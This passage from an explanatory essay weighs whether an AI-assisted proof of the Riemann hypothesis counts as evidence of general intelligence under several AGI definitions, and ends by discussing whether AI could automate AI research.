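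Failure to produce a prize-level result would be stronger evidence against general intelligence under a more demanding definition, such as Amodei's. It might also be stronger evidence because a company can run thousands of copies of an AI system for years. It isn't surprising when one person never proves a theorem, but it would be strange if 10,000 generally intelligent mathematicians worked together for a decade and found nothing important. Perhaps a system that its developer can copy freely should be compared with a research community, since communities do make prize-level discoveries.

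### The Riemann proof under three definitions

People who agree on the facts can still reach different conclusions because they define general intelligence differently. Chollet's definition concerns how fast a system learns, while the other two in the table below concern how well it performs.

| Definition | What it measures | What the Riemann proof adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet (2019) | How efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks | Evidence of skill, but no verdict without knowing how much training the skill took |
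| Google DeepMind's levels of AGI | How well a system does most cognitive tasks compared with skilled adults | A very high rating in one field |
| The ten abilities | How closely a system matches a well-educated adult across ten areas | Nothing, because an earlier model already had full marks in mathematics |

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed the levels of AGI. Each level sets a minimum standard that a general system must reach on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the thresholds: matching the median skilled adult for "Competent", reaching the 90th percentile for "Expert", reaching the 99th for "Virtuoso", and exceeding everybody for "Superhuman". The scheme rates narrow systems separately, and AlphaGo counts as a virtuoso narrow AI.

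This scheme treats research mathematics as one task among many. Claude's part in the Riemann proof might justify the highest or second-highest rating on that task, depending on how much credit goes to Alpöge. A system with that rating would still fall short of "Competent AGI" if it did worse than the median skilled adult at most other tasks. But a few embarrassing failures wouldn't disqualify it, because it only has to meet the standard on most tasks. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks, so the scheme alone doesn't determine how many failures are too many.

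Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, are more exact. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they adapt tests that psychologists use on people. Ten abilities count for 10 points each, and 100 points means AGI. They gave GPT-4 a total of 27 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a total of 57:

| Ability | GPT-5's points out of 10 |
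|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 |
| Visual processing | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 6 |
| Speed | 3 |

The mathematics section stops at calculus, and GPT-5 already had all 10 points, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis couldn't score any higher. This is sensible because the standard is an educated adult, who couldn't prove the hypothesis either. The scores are out of date, though, and don't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

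GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, such as remembering the plot of a film or a user's corrections from one occasion to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets strength in one area hide the complete absence of another. A system that scored zero on storing memories and full marks on everything else would average 90, which looks close to AGI. Multiplying the scores together instead would give that system zero.

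Multiplying seems too harsh. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events or facts, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests, and few people would deny that he was generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) takes a stricter view. It says the definition requires a system to match people across the whole profile, so the systems tested in 2025 fail. It also notes that the definition doesn't make clear whether performing well in response to prompts is enough.

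### What the proofs are better evidence for

AI systems' past results are a better guide to future performance in mathematics than in any other field. The systems have succeeded in number theory, fluid equations and the theory of computation, and Lean has checked many of the proofs. Aaronson observed on 20 November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though people had retracted several without one. Someone who gives a similar system a new mathematical problem can therefore reasonably expect useful work, though not success every time.

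The next most plausible inference is that AI will also do well at other work that software can check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Programming offers some direct evidence, because shortening the proof's Lean code was a large programming task. That task was unusually favourable, though, since most software has no complete test of whether it does what its users want.

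Yudkowsky mainly worries that testable work includes improving AI's ability to build AI. Wang goes further and says models will soon be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. Understanding AI agrees that proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that improves AI models, but says nobody knows whether faster progress will follow. It also considers the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

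The evidence on whether AI can do AI research is partly independent of the proofs. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes programs and tests them, had sped up one of the calculations used to train the company's Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1%. This small gain came in the kind of work where a computer can measure success in minutes.

Much of AI research can't be checked quickly. To find out whether a new training method works at full scale, a company may have to pay for weeks of training. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth the expense before there are any results to check. Some aims have no agreed test at all. A company can measure whether a change makes a model faster, but it has no comparable way to establish that a model will behave honestly in situations nobody has tried.
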